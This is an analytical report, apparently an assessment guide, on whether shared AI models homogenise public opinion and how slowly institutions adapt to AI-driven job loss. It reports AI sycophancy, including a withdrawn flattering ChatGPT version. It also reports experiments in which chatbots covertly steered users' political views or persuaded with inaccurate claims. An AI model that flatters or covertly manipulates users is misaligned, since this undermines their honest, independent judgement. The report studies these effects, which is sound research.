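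Homogenisation is the fall in the gap, and it is the same whether the shared model sits at 50 or at 80. Slant is the model's distance from the average opinion, and it determines how far the average moves. Persuasion is the size of *w*. A provider that removes all slant from the example model therefore stops the average from shifting but does not prevent homogenisation, because a central model still draws both people towards the centre.

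For two people who are equally persuadable, the new gap is:

new gap = (1 − w) × old gap + w × distance between the models' positions

The gap shrinks only if the models' positions are closer together than the users' positions. Two competing models at 40 and 60 would still narrow the gap between these two people to 38, while models at 20 and 80 would widen it.

The formula is crude because it reduces an opinion to one number and gives everybody the same *w*. Someone who has campaigned for tenants for twenty years will change their opinion less than someone who has never thought about rent. Some people may react against the model, which would make their *w* negative. Still, the formula shows that an assessor needs to know users' initial opinions as well as the model's answers.

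### Tailoring and flattery

Giving people different models would avoid pulling everyone to the same place, but it could polarise them instead. Maham and Küspert noted that OpenAI was already planning a customisable ChatGPT in 2023, and they feared echo chambers. Suppose four people hold opinions of 25, 35, 65 and 75. The first two use a model at 20 and the others use a model at 80. With the same *w* as before, they move to 24.5, 33.5, 66.5 and 75.5. The gap within each pair shrinks from 10 to 9, but the distance between the pairs' averages grows from 40 to 42, and the spread of opinion across all four people increases. This polarisation needs a different remedy from homogenisation.

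A model can produce the same result without anyone designing it to. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and training on ratings can encourage it because people tend to like answers that agree with them. In 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an overly flattering version of ChatGPT. The company concluded that such personality problems should block a launch, and admitted that personal advice had not been a primary focus (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic later reported sycophantic behaviour in 38% of Claude conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, though the rate was generally lower (quoted in Willison, May 2026).

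In the table, a model that merely repeats a user's opinion leaves it at 30 or 70. But the user might otherwise have spent that time talking to a neighbour who disagreed. If those conversations would have narrowed the gap to 36, a model that replaces them keeps it at 40. If the model repeats the opinion slightly more strongly each time, the gap widens.

OpenAI's objective default is meant to prevent this kind of flattery. Constantin reports that the same revision adds guidance on using past chats and memories, which can make answers more useful but also gives the model more clues about a user's politics. An assessor should therefore ask the example model about rent control with several different user histories. The concern is homogenisation if the answers barely differ, and division if they follow each user's politics.

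### From one answer to a whole population

For the spread of opinion in Europe to fall, several conditions have to hold together.

**The models people use must take similar positions.** Providers train on much of the same public text and use similar rating methods. They may also absorb one another's principles. Anthropic has released its constitution for anyone to use for any purpose, and *Open problems with Claude’s Constitution* predicts that the text will spread into the training data of other companies' models. But companies write different specifications (Microsoft published its own in September 2026), and system prompts make individual products answer differently. An assessor therefore needs to compare answers across providers and across the products built on each model.

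**Many people must use models on the subject in question.** Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. In the United States, about 5.75% of conversations in Claude's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and in about 0.01% users asked whom or what to vote for. If the example model's 40 million users each held 20 conversations a month and the same shares applied, about 46 million conversations a month would touch on these subjects, but users would ask for voting advice in only 80,000. Any influence would then come mostly through ordinary requests, such as for a news summary or an explanation of a housing law, where the user may not notice an opinion in the answer.

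The number of users also limits how far one model can change the whole population. Spread is usually measured by the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average, or by its square, the variance. If a share *s* of the population uses a model that sits at the average opinion, and the users are otherwise typical, then:

share of variance left = 1 − s × [1 − (1 − w)²]

The example model's users are about 9% of the EU's 450 million people. If *w* is 0.1, the share of the variance left is 1 − 0.089 × 0.19, or 98.3%, so the standard deviation falls by less than 1%. If several models with the same position reached 80% of the population, the standard deviation would fall by about 8%.

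**The influence must last, and the model's answers must differ from what users would otherwise have read.** Ten successive moves towards the same model would shrink the gap between our two people from 40 to 14 only if they did not drift back between moves. If a search engine would have given them the same three arguments against rent control, the model has changed only the source of their opinion.

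**The effect compounds only if model-written text is used as training data.** This can happen because people publish what models write, and developers collect it with other online text. Suppose that 10% of human writing on housing defends some unusual policy, and that each model's output defends it half as often as the model's training text. If every new model learned only from its predecessor's output, the share would fall to 5%, then 2.5%, then 1.25%. But if half of the training text still came from people who defended the policy as often as before, the share of training text defending it would settle at about 6.7%. Filtering and fresh human writing can therefore stop the decline, though they do not restore the original share. Homogenisation can begin even if model-written text is not reused for training, but it is then much easier to reverse.

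### Monoculture and knowledge collapse

The formula deals with opinions, but sharing a model can do harm even if nobody's opinion changes. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) study what happens when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single disease can devastate a region that grows only one crop. In their main example, two firms hire from the same applicants, and each can rank them with a shared algorithm or with its own human judgement. They prove that even when the algorithm is more accurate and each firm is right to choose it, the two firms together can hire worse people than if both had relied on human judgement.

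In an invented example, two firms hire one after the other from three applicants, one clearly the best and the other two equally good. An algorithm ranks the best applicant first 57% of the time, second 28% and last 15%. A human reviewer is slightly less accurate, at 55%, 28% and 17%. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two, so they miss the best applicant 15% of the time. If each uses its own reviewer, the first firm passes her over 45% of the time. The second firm then misses her only if its reviewer independently prefers the remaining rival, which happens 31% of the time. Both firms therefore miss her about 14% of the time (45% × 31%). The separate reviewers miss her less often, despite being less accurate, because they give her a second chance. With these numbers, though, each firm still improves its own prospects by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other does.

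The equivalent for rent control would be a ministry, a newspaper and an opposition party that all draft their analysis with the same model. Each may get a better one than its own staff would have written. But if the model overlooks a workable housing policy, all three will miss it, and none can point it out to the others. The result holds only if the algorithm is just a little better than the people it replaces, because the gains from a much better one would outweigh the loss of independence.

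In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) models people who can learn from the full range of sources at full price or from AI at a discount, where AI covers only the middle of the range. Choosing AI can be sensible for each person even as the community gradually loses sight of unusual ideas. In the default version of the model, a 20% discount left public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount. People who notice the value of rare knowledge will pay for it, so collapse is not inevitable. It becomes more likely if each generation assumes that the range of ideas it inherits is the full range.

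Peterson's conclusion depends on the assumption that AI leaves out uncommon views. Somebody who asks a current model for the strongest unorthodox case on housing will often get one within seconds, with far less effort than searching a library. His account of narrowing better fits people who accept the default answer. It is therefore important for an assessor to find out how often users of the example model ask for alternatives, and whether its answers include any when they don't.

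### When agreement is a loss

Growing agreement on a well-established fact, such as the safety of vaccines, is usually good. A provider that treated every fall in disagreement as harm would end up defending false beliefs for the sake of variety.

Values are different, because no measurement can establish how much a tenant's security should count against an owner's freedom. When people converge on such a question, there may be no minority left to notice the harm in the majority's choice. Maham and Küspert warn that the values embedded in models can be too static. Many moral changes began with views that few people held, and a model that reflects the consensus at the time of its training could slow the next one. But not all convergence on values is a loss, since hardly anyone would regret a fall in support for political violence.

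Most political questions mix facts and values. A debate about rent caps, for example, involves the factual question of whether they reduce the number of flats on offer and the value question of whether secure tenancies justify a smaller supply. The assessor of the example model should measure its effect on each separately. For the factual part, the assessor should check whether users are moving towards the best available evidence, since a population can also converge on a mistake. For the part about values, the assessor should check whether people who disagree with the model can still find, state and defend their position.

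How people come to agree also matters. Askell and Carlsmith compare healthy reliance on AI to trusting a good doctor or an encyclopedia, which is appropriate if the trust depends on how reliable the source is. Two populations could hold the same correct views on rent caps, one because its members weighed the evidence and the other because its members repeat the model's answers. A survey of opinions would find no difference between them until the model gave a wrong answer and the second population repeated it.

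## Measuring whether opinions become more alike

An assessor of the rent-control scenario can look for evidence in the example model's answers, in the opinions of people who read them and in the opinions of the whole population. Slant and narrowing need separate measurements at each level. Suppose people's views on rent control average 50 on a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of 25. If a model's answers average 65 with the same standard deviation, they are slanted but as varied as the public's views. If they average 50 with a standard deviation of 5, they are far less varied than the public's views but not slanted.

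### Surveys and political questionnaires

The simplest method is to give a model a survey written for people. OpinionQA, published by Santurkar and colleagues in 2023, compares a model's answers with those of 60 demographic groups in the United States (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, *Clash of Languages*, 2026). Such comparisons often produce a single distance between two sets of answers, which doesn't distinguish slant from narrowing. One common measure is how far answers would have to move, on average, to turn one set into the other. If answers follow a bell curve, the slanted model above is 15 points from the public by that measure and the narrow one is 16. An assessor should therefore report the average and the spread as well.

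Other researchers use the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements and places respondents on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Chat models have often scored in the libertarian-left quadrant. But a model may answer differently when it can write freely than when it has to pick one of four options. Röttger and others compared the two formats in 2024 and questioned how robust the earlier results were.

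Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, have since measured how much the set-up affects the scores. They gave the test to eight open-weight models in 14 languages, sampling 300 set-ups that varied in features such as instructions, answer format and order of options. Most models still leaned libertarian-left on average, but scores shifted considerably with the phrasing, the language, the answer format and whether a model could reason in its own words before choosing.

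They also reconstructed the test's unpublished scoring by submitting 372 random sets of answers, and found that one of the 62 statements affects neither axis. In their design, a model that guesses at random ends up at the centre on average, so the smallest models' central scores may show only that those models hardly responded to the content of the statements. The centre of the compass is also not the average European's position, because the test has barely changed since 2001.

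The example model's assessor would learn almost nothing from a single run of this test. An average over several hundred wordings would be a decent measure of slant, but it wouldn't measure narrowing, because two models can get the same coordinates while disagreeing on most of the statements.

### Even-handedness tests

Developers increasingly test models with matched requests. For example, an evaluator asks the model for one essay in favour of rent caps and another against them, and a second model grades whether both sides got equally good help. Anthropic's version covers 60 categories and nine types of task, according to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026).

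Amayuelas and colleagues applied Anthropic's grading method to 11 models from nine developers, in 16 languages and on 14 topics. The grader rated 14.5% of the 12,318 pairs uneven. Uneven pairs were most common on gender, immigration and climate change, where only 60 to 75% of pairs were even-handed. The imbalance ran in the same direction in all 11 models. The overall share of even-handed pairs ranged from 85.9% to 97.2% depending on which of three grading models was used, but the worst topics and the direction of the imbalance were the same with all three.

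For homogenisation, the fact that the models lean in the same direction matters more than the 14.5% figure, because a customer who leaves one of them over its handling of immigration would find the same imbalance in the next.

The same team had each model write passages for, against and neutrally about a topic, then measured where the neutral passages fell between the other two. The wording of the request accounted for 88% of all the variation, even when the team removed the randomness from the models' choice of words. Of the remaining systematic variation, the language of the request explained 62% and the choice of model 12%. A Spaniard and a Greek using the same model may therefore read accounts that differ more than those read by two Spaniards using different models. Some of the language effect may come from the translations, because the team used only one set of translated phrases. If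 the effect is real, Europe's many languages preserve some variety that a choice between providers does not.

Developers choose which tests to report, so their published scores need some caution. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) gives the company's own model the best result in its comparison. In a Washington Post test, the model presented both sides on 80% of hot-button questions, and every other model leaned further left. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) used people instead of a machine grader and measured whether both political sides in the United States approved of an answer. By that standard, the default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama lean liberal. Balanced answers reduced approval by less than 10% compared with one-sided ones, so developers have no strong commercial reason to slant answers.

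All of these are tests of slant, so a provider could pass them without making its model's answers any more varied.

### Whether models give the same answers

To measure narrowing, researchers can ask an open question many times and see how much the answers vary. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 leading models 100 open-ended questions from real users, 50 times each. They turned every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content, and calculated the similarity of each pair, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

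Whether 0.8 is high depends on the comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared it with answers to unrelated questions, which scored 0.1 to 0.2, but they acknowledge in their revised paper that this is not a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of answers that respond to the same question with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median pair scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the stricter comparison still shows some convergence, but much less than the first one suggested.

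Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some answers dominate. A river appeared in 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither team knows how often people would do so if asked. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out but dropped it because they suspected that language models had written most of the crowd workers' answers.

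*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) measures similarity by counting exact matches instead of using embeddings. The study put 96 prompts to 105 models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, eight times each, and asked for one-word answers. Asked to name a tree, the models said "oak" 95% of the time. Asked to pick a word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 28 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the total.

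Each model's score is the average "surprisal" of its answers, measured in bits:

surprisal = −log₂(share of the other models' answers that are the same)

An answer that the other models give half the time scores 1 bit, and one they give an eighth of the time scores 3. Parikh adjusts the share slightly so that a unique answer does not get an infinite score. Average scores ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's small Phi-4. The answers of OpenAI's models became more common, with the average falling from 2.06 for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol, while some recent Claude models gave less common answers than earlier ones. Across all the companies, there is no clear trend over time after adjusting for model size.

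Unlike the other two, Parikh's study also compares models with people. Psychologists have long asked people to list members of a category, and the models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories where he could compare them. This is good evidence that models vary less than people in small, arbitrary choices, but weaker evidence about politics, where developers have trained models to be careful and users rarely want a one-word answer.

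Users can also get more variety by asking for it. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their prompts to request something original, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise. A provider should therefore test its model with the prompts its users write.

### Writing with an assistant

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), by Jakesch and colleagues, is an early experiment on writing assistants that favour one side of an issue. Participants wrote a social-media post, some with such an assistant. Those who had the assistant were more likely than the control group to take its side in the post, and their opinions in a later attitude survey were also closer to its side than the control group's. The effect also appeared among people who spent five minutes on five sentences,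 so haste does not explain it. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers the explanation that people who write with such an assistant spend less effort recalling their own ideas and more on judging and developing the ones it suggests.

These experiments concern slant. To measure narrowing, researchers compare the texts of many writers with one another. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) summarises two well-known results. Doshi and Hauser found that when writers received AI ideas, readers judged their stories more creative individually, but the stories resembled each other more. Padmakumar and He found less varied content among people who wrote with a model trained on human feedback. The review in *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reports that brainstorming with a model also produces a narrower set of ideas than brainstorming without one. All three results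 come from controlled comparisons, so they establish that the assistance caused the similarity. However, they concern what people wrote on a set task, which may differ from what they believe.

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) examines political opinion more directly. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs on three political proposals, then received versions by Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT, which they could edit until they reflected their views. Participants edited the AI versions only 23% of the time and preferred them to their own in 63% of cases. About 10,000 readers then rated both versions without knowing which was which.

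With AI help, the writers seemed to readers 4.5 points more extreme in their politics on a 100-point scale. They also seemed more alike on 22 of the 29 attributes that readers rated. For instance, the standard deviation of apparent confidence fell from 24.1 to 20.5, mainly because the model made hesitant writers sound sure of themselves. These findings are compatible because people who sound similarly articulate and confident can still disagree strongly. An assessor who measured only the similarity of the texts could mistake a more uniform style for agreement, even though readers saw the positions as more extreme.

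The effect went in the same direction for all three models, so switching assistants would not have helped the writers much. Warnings did not help either, since people who had read that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme edited the text no more often than others did.

### Persuasion in conversation

Persuasion experiments measure how far a conversation moves people towards a position. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison of AI and skilled human persuaders, with 18,978 conversations. In the studies of attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked by text with a human or an AI persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

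AI moved participants 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite debaters. The debaters, four of them world champions, had picked the issues and prepared for them. AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of claims it made, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. Inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones.

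When the team contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), which is still notable for one short conversation. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Other experiments also found that models can usually persuade people when told to. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. In *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025), likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris after six minutes with a chatbot that favoured her. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), models discussed conspiracy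 theories with 3,996 Americans and could raise or lower belief in them, depending on which side they were told to argue. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracies.

Participants in these experiments are paid to have the persuasive conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a full-featured assistant, let American voters get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For one group, the assistant quietly argued against the user's view of a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had the ordinary assistant, and one of them finished with a single, openly persuasive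 conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on the proposal, the covert argument would have shifted the result by about 1 percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7) and the open conversation by 21 points.

Users seldom encountered the covert argument. The subject came up in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added economic news and conversation starters after five weeks to create more openings. Low exposure does not fully explain the result, because the third of users with the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, yet their opinions moved no further. A passing remark in a conversation about something else apparently persuades much less than a sustained argument.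 Users also rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to go on using it.

Velez and colleagues point out that a determined company could do more, for example by training the model to persuade instead of only changing its instructions, but they also chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to move. The rent-control scenario falls somewhere between their two treatments. A tenant who asks the example model whether rent caps work gets a full answer rather than a passing remark, but the model is not trying to persuade her. In one test resembling this scenario, participants had to discuss social media with an assistant that presented it favourably. Their views moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later.

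The experiment can also be read as a small test of narrowing, because the assistant argued against each user's view. Opponents of a basic income moved 0.057 standard deviations towards it and supporters moved 0.022 away from it, so the gap between them shrank by about 0.08. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, set out to produce this effect and found a much larger one. In the first of his two trials, with a representative American sample, AI cut polarisation by 20 percentage points, and the effects lasted a month. The two experiments show that chatbots can bring people's opinions closer together when instructed to, but they don't establish that chatbots do so by default.

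Conversations with AI can also change how confident people are in their views and how they plan to act. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations about issues including housing reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, and the model could not make them more confident even when instructed to. People who are less sure of a view may be easier to persuade later, though the experiment did not test that. In *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026), some of about 4,000 Americans talked about inflation for up to five minutes with an AI assistant that had not been instructed to persuade them. Their explanations of inflation hardly changed, but their spending plans responded to the assistant's advice, which was generally to cut back. Similar advice can evidently change how people act on their beliefs without changing the beliefs.

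### How many people a study needs

Studies that find no effect are easy to overrate. Suppose an assessor wants to detect a 1-point shift in average opinion on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25. For two equal groups, the usual formula is:

people per group = 2 × (2.8 × standard deviation ÷ shift)²

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84, which gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of that size. The study therefore needs 2 × (2.8 × 25 ÷ 1)² = 9,800 people per group, or about 10,000.

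A study with 200 people per group would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 4.9 points. Even if it found no difference, opinion might still have shifted by 4 points, which is enough to decide many elections.

Narrowing is harder to detect, because a sample measures the spread of opinion less precisely than people tend to expect. If opinions roughly follow a bell curve, the number needed per group is:

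people per group = (2.8 ÷ proportional fall in the standard deviation)²

| Change to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| Average shifts by 5 points | about 400 |
| Average shifts by 1 point | about 10,000 |
| Standard deviation falls from 25 to 23 (8%) | about 1,100 |
| Standard deviation falls from 25 to 24 (4%) | about 4,700 |
| Standard deviation falls from 25 to 24.75 (1%) | about 78,000 |

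The table uses logarithms for the larger falls, which changes the numbers slightly. The last row is roughly the effect the example model might have on the whole EU population if each user moved a tenth of the way towards it. An ordinary opinion poll of 1,000 people would be far too small to detect that effect.

A study of the average needs far fewer people if it asks the same people before and after. If their earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8, it needs only 36% as many, or about 3,500 per group for the 1-point shift. With earlier data, Velez and colleagues got a standard error of 0.018 standard deviations from the 2,566 people in their final comparison. Without that data, it would have been about 0.040.

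### Published text and public opinion

Researchers can measure this across a population by comparing what people published before and after language models became common. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) compares entries to programming contests on the website Kaggle from 2019 to mid-2026. Over that period, entries to the same contest became more alike in the literal wording of their code. More contestants also used 42 as the starting value for their random numbers, an old programmers' joke that language models reproduce. Burtch found no evidence that contestants' approaches to the problems had converged.

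This is a useful warning against inferring shared ideas from shared phrasing, for example by counting stock phrases in newspaper columns on housing. But Burtch measured approach with embeddings, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that embedding similarity is only a modest guide to whether two texts express the same idea. He could therefore have missed a real but moderate convergence in approach. Programmers also have a reason to converge on a good method with or without AI, because they want their code to work.

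For opinions, the equivalent would be a long-running survey that repeats the same questions. An assessor would track the average answer, the standard deviation and the share of people at each end of the scale. A fall in the spread would be easy to calculate but much harder to attribute to AI. Hundreds of millions of people started using similar models within a few years, while housing costs, governments and news coverage were also changing, and there is no otherwise identical Europe without chatbots to use as a comparison.

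Comparing users with non-users solves only part of the problem. Suppose the standard deviation of opinions falls from 25 to 24 among people who use chatbots and from 25 to 24.6 among people who don't. Chatbots might have caused the extra fall of 0.6, or users might be younger people whose opinions were already converging. Non-users also read articles that others wrote with AI and talk to people who use it, so AI may have caused part of their fall of 0.4. The comparison could therefore overstate or understate AI's effect.

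When the provider of the example model releases a version that handles rent control differently, it could give that version to a random half of its customers first and survey consenting users in both halves some months later. Outside researchers cannot run this experiment. The comparison would isolate the effect of the change, which is what the scenario describes, but it would not show how both versions had already affected people's opinions.

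Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI were as persuasive in practice as in experiments, campaigns and intelligence agencies would be using it with visible results, and there is no evidence of that. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks it may be difficult to turn AI's persuasiveness into real influence. Their argument is strong against dramatic effects from deliberate campaigns but much weaker against homogenisation, which needs no campaign and could narrow the spread of opinion by a percent or two without anyone being in a position to detect it.

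### From similar answers to similar beliefs

Studies of models and studies of users both find that AI makes texts more alike. Models from competing companies give similar answers, and a single answer can make up 95% of the total. People who write with these models also produce more similar work. The evidence that beliefs are becoming more alike is weaker than the studies of models alone would suggest. In everyday use, even a model instructed to change people's minds barely did so.

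Part of the mismatch arises because the studies vary different things. The persuasion experiments compare a model that argues for a position with one that does not, so they measure the effect of a slant. In the eight-week experiment, the control group also used a chatbot throughout. If ordinary chatbot use had been making opinions more alike, it would have done so in every group, and the comparison could not have revealed it. The small effect of the covert slant is therefore good evidence against one way of steering opinion, but it provides very little evidence about the effect of everyone sharing the same assistant.

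No published experiment appears to have shown that uniform model output narrows what people believe. To show this, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use one shared model, several clearly different models or none for months, then compare the spread of beliefs within each group. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) has the closest design, with groups that used no AI, one general assistant or two assistants with different roles, but it measures the variety of ideas in people's writing rather than their beliefs.

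Until someone runs such a study on beliefs, an assessor has to work with a range. If a user starts at 50, hears the case for a position at 100 and moves 12.9 points, *w* in the formula for her new opinion is 0.26. If 1.9 points of that shift remain months later, *w* is about 0.04. With 0.04 as a working figure for lasting influence, the example model would reduce the standard deviation of opinion across the EU by about 0.35%. If several models with the same position reached 80% of the population, the standard deviation would fall by about 3%. The effect would be smaller if an ordinary answer is less persuasive than a 14-minute argument, as it probably is. Years of repeated answers could make it larger, although Velez and colleagues saw no clear build-up over their eight weeks. The lower end of the range is zero, and a provider that wants to rule out the upper end would need a study with about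 4,700 people in each group.

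## Assessing whether society is adapting too slowly

Much of the harm in the claims-handler scenario depends on people who have never used the example model. Insurers replace most of their junior claims handlers within 18 months, and how much the handlers lose depends partly on whether a public retraining scheme opens in one year or in four. An assessor therefore has to estimate how fast AI is causing a change, how fast institutions respond to it, and how much people suffer in the meantime.

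### From cultural lag to adaptation

The American sociologist William Ogburn introduced the term "cultural lag" in *Social Change with Respect to Culture and Original Nature* (1922). He argued that technology often changes before the laws, customs and institutions built around the older technology, and that social problems arise in the meantime. One of his examples was workers' compensation, which American states introduced decades after factory machinery had made injuries common.

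Institutions are sometimes right not to catch up with technology. A university that goes back to handwritten exams, for example, has arguably responded well to chatbots. Adaptation lag ends when the response is adequate, so an assessor has to decide beforehand what would count as adequate.

Responding early is also difficult, as David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society could easily change it but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people depend on the technology and changing it is expensive. The European Commission faced the first of these problems in 2021, when its proposal for the AI Act had no category for models without a particular purpose.

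Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given level of diffusion of a given AI capability. They hold fixed what AI can do and who has it, and ask what the rest of society can change. Harm, in their account, follows a chain of five stages: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and wider impact. Companies and regulators can act on development and diffusion, for example by restricting access to a model. Adaptation acts on the remaining stages:

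- **Avoidance** makes a harmful use harder or more costly. If criminals use a model to write emails that trick staff into revealing passwords, a company can hide its staff's contact details.
- **Defence** makes the use less likely to succeed. The company can train its staff to recognise such emails.
- **Remedy** limits the damage once the attack has succeeded. The company can keep misleading documents on its servers, so that a thief cannot tell which ones are real.

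For the claims handlers, requiring insurers to consult staff before automating would be avoidance, moving trainees to other work in the firm would be defence, and income support would be remedy. Bernardi and colleagues note that a remedy can leave people better off than before if the compensation exceeds their previous earnings.

To adapt, society has to identify a risk, find a suitable response, carry it out and check whether it works. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to keep doing this. An assessor can divide the lag into the time needed to notice a problem, agree on a response and carry it out. With smoking, most of the lag came after the problem was noticed, since governments took decades to act on harms that were already widely understood.

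### A ratio, and a better clock

A simple measure compares the speed of the response with the speed of the technology:

lag ratio = response time ÷ time between capability changes

ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, provides a recent capability change. When the test came out in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79%, as Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. That took about eight months. The European Commission states that the AI Office will review the Code of Practice "at least every two years", so the interval could be as long as 24 months:

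24 ÷ 8 = 3

With a ratio of 3, three changes are awaiting a response at any time if the AI Office can work on them in parallel. If it can deal with only one at a time, it responds to three of the nine changes that arrive in six years.

The 24 months are only a rough estimate of the response time. The AI Office may update the Code sooner, but revising it after a review would take more time, and the first Code took about a year to write. If a revision also takes 12 months, the response comes 12 months after a change that occurs just before a review and 36 months after one that occurs just after a review. The ratio then lies between 1.5 and 4.5.

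The eight months are a worse problem, because the rise in the ARC-AGI-3 score did not itself cause anyone to lose a job or fail an exam. Before a capability affects many people, somebody has to build a product with it, and employers have to buy it, learn where it fails and reorganise work around it. Even the date of the capability change depends on how the model is tested. The same GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

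It is better to start timing when something measurable changes for the people affected, for instance when hiring of claims handlers falls 10% below hiring in similar occupations, and to stop when an adequate response reaches most of those affected. In the scenario, the change takes 18 months and the response takes 48, a ratio of 2.7.

Even this ratio does not measure the size of the harm. Suppose 9,000 handlers lose their jobs at a steady rate over the 18 months, so that they wait an average of 39 months for the scheme to open. If none of them finds comparable work before then, they lose 351,000 person-months of employment in total. If each finds comparable work after ten months, they lose 90,000 and the scheme opens 20 months after the last of them has been rehired, but the ratio is still 2.7.

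The ratio also depends on how large a change must be to count. If an occupation loses 1% of its jobs every month and a response takes 20 months, the ratio is 4 if the assessor counts every 5% loss and 2 if the assessor counts every 10% loss. The assessor should therefore set this threshold before looking at the data, and report the harm alongside the ratio.

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) instead specifies a shock and measures the resources that would help a society cope with it. For the claims handlers, these might include savings, vacancies in similar occupations and places on training courses. An assessor could measure them before anyone loses a job. It is less clear which matter most, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current resilience efforts as "uneven and largely untested".

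### Employment

The most detailed evidence of disruption concerns young workers in the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which updates a study first published in August 2025, uses payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. It divides occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups has fallen by about 11% since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while employment in the other three has grown by about 10%. Employment in the two most exposed groups is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

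Employers are mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Employment has fallen in occupations where people mainly use AI to take over workers' tasks, and has held steady or grown where they mainly use it to support workers. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the most exposed group.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the shortfall. Some of it emerged before ChatGPT, and it shrinks when they account for occupations' education levels. It is also larger in their sample, which overrepresents large firms and AI-exposed occupations, than in national surveys. But it has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it persists when they exclude technology firms.

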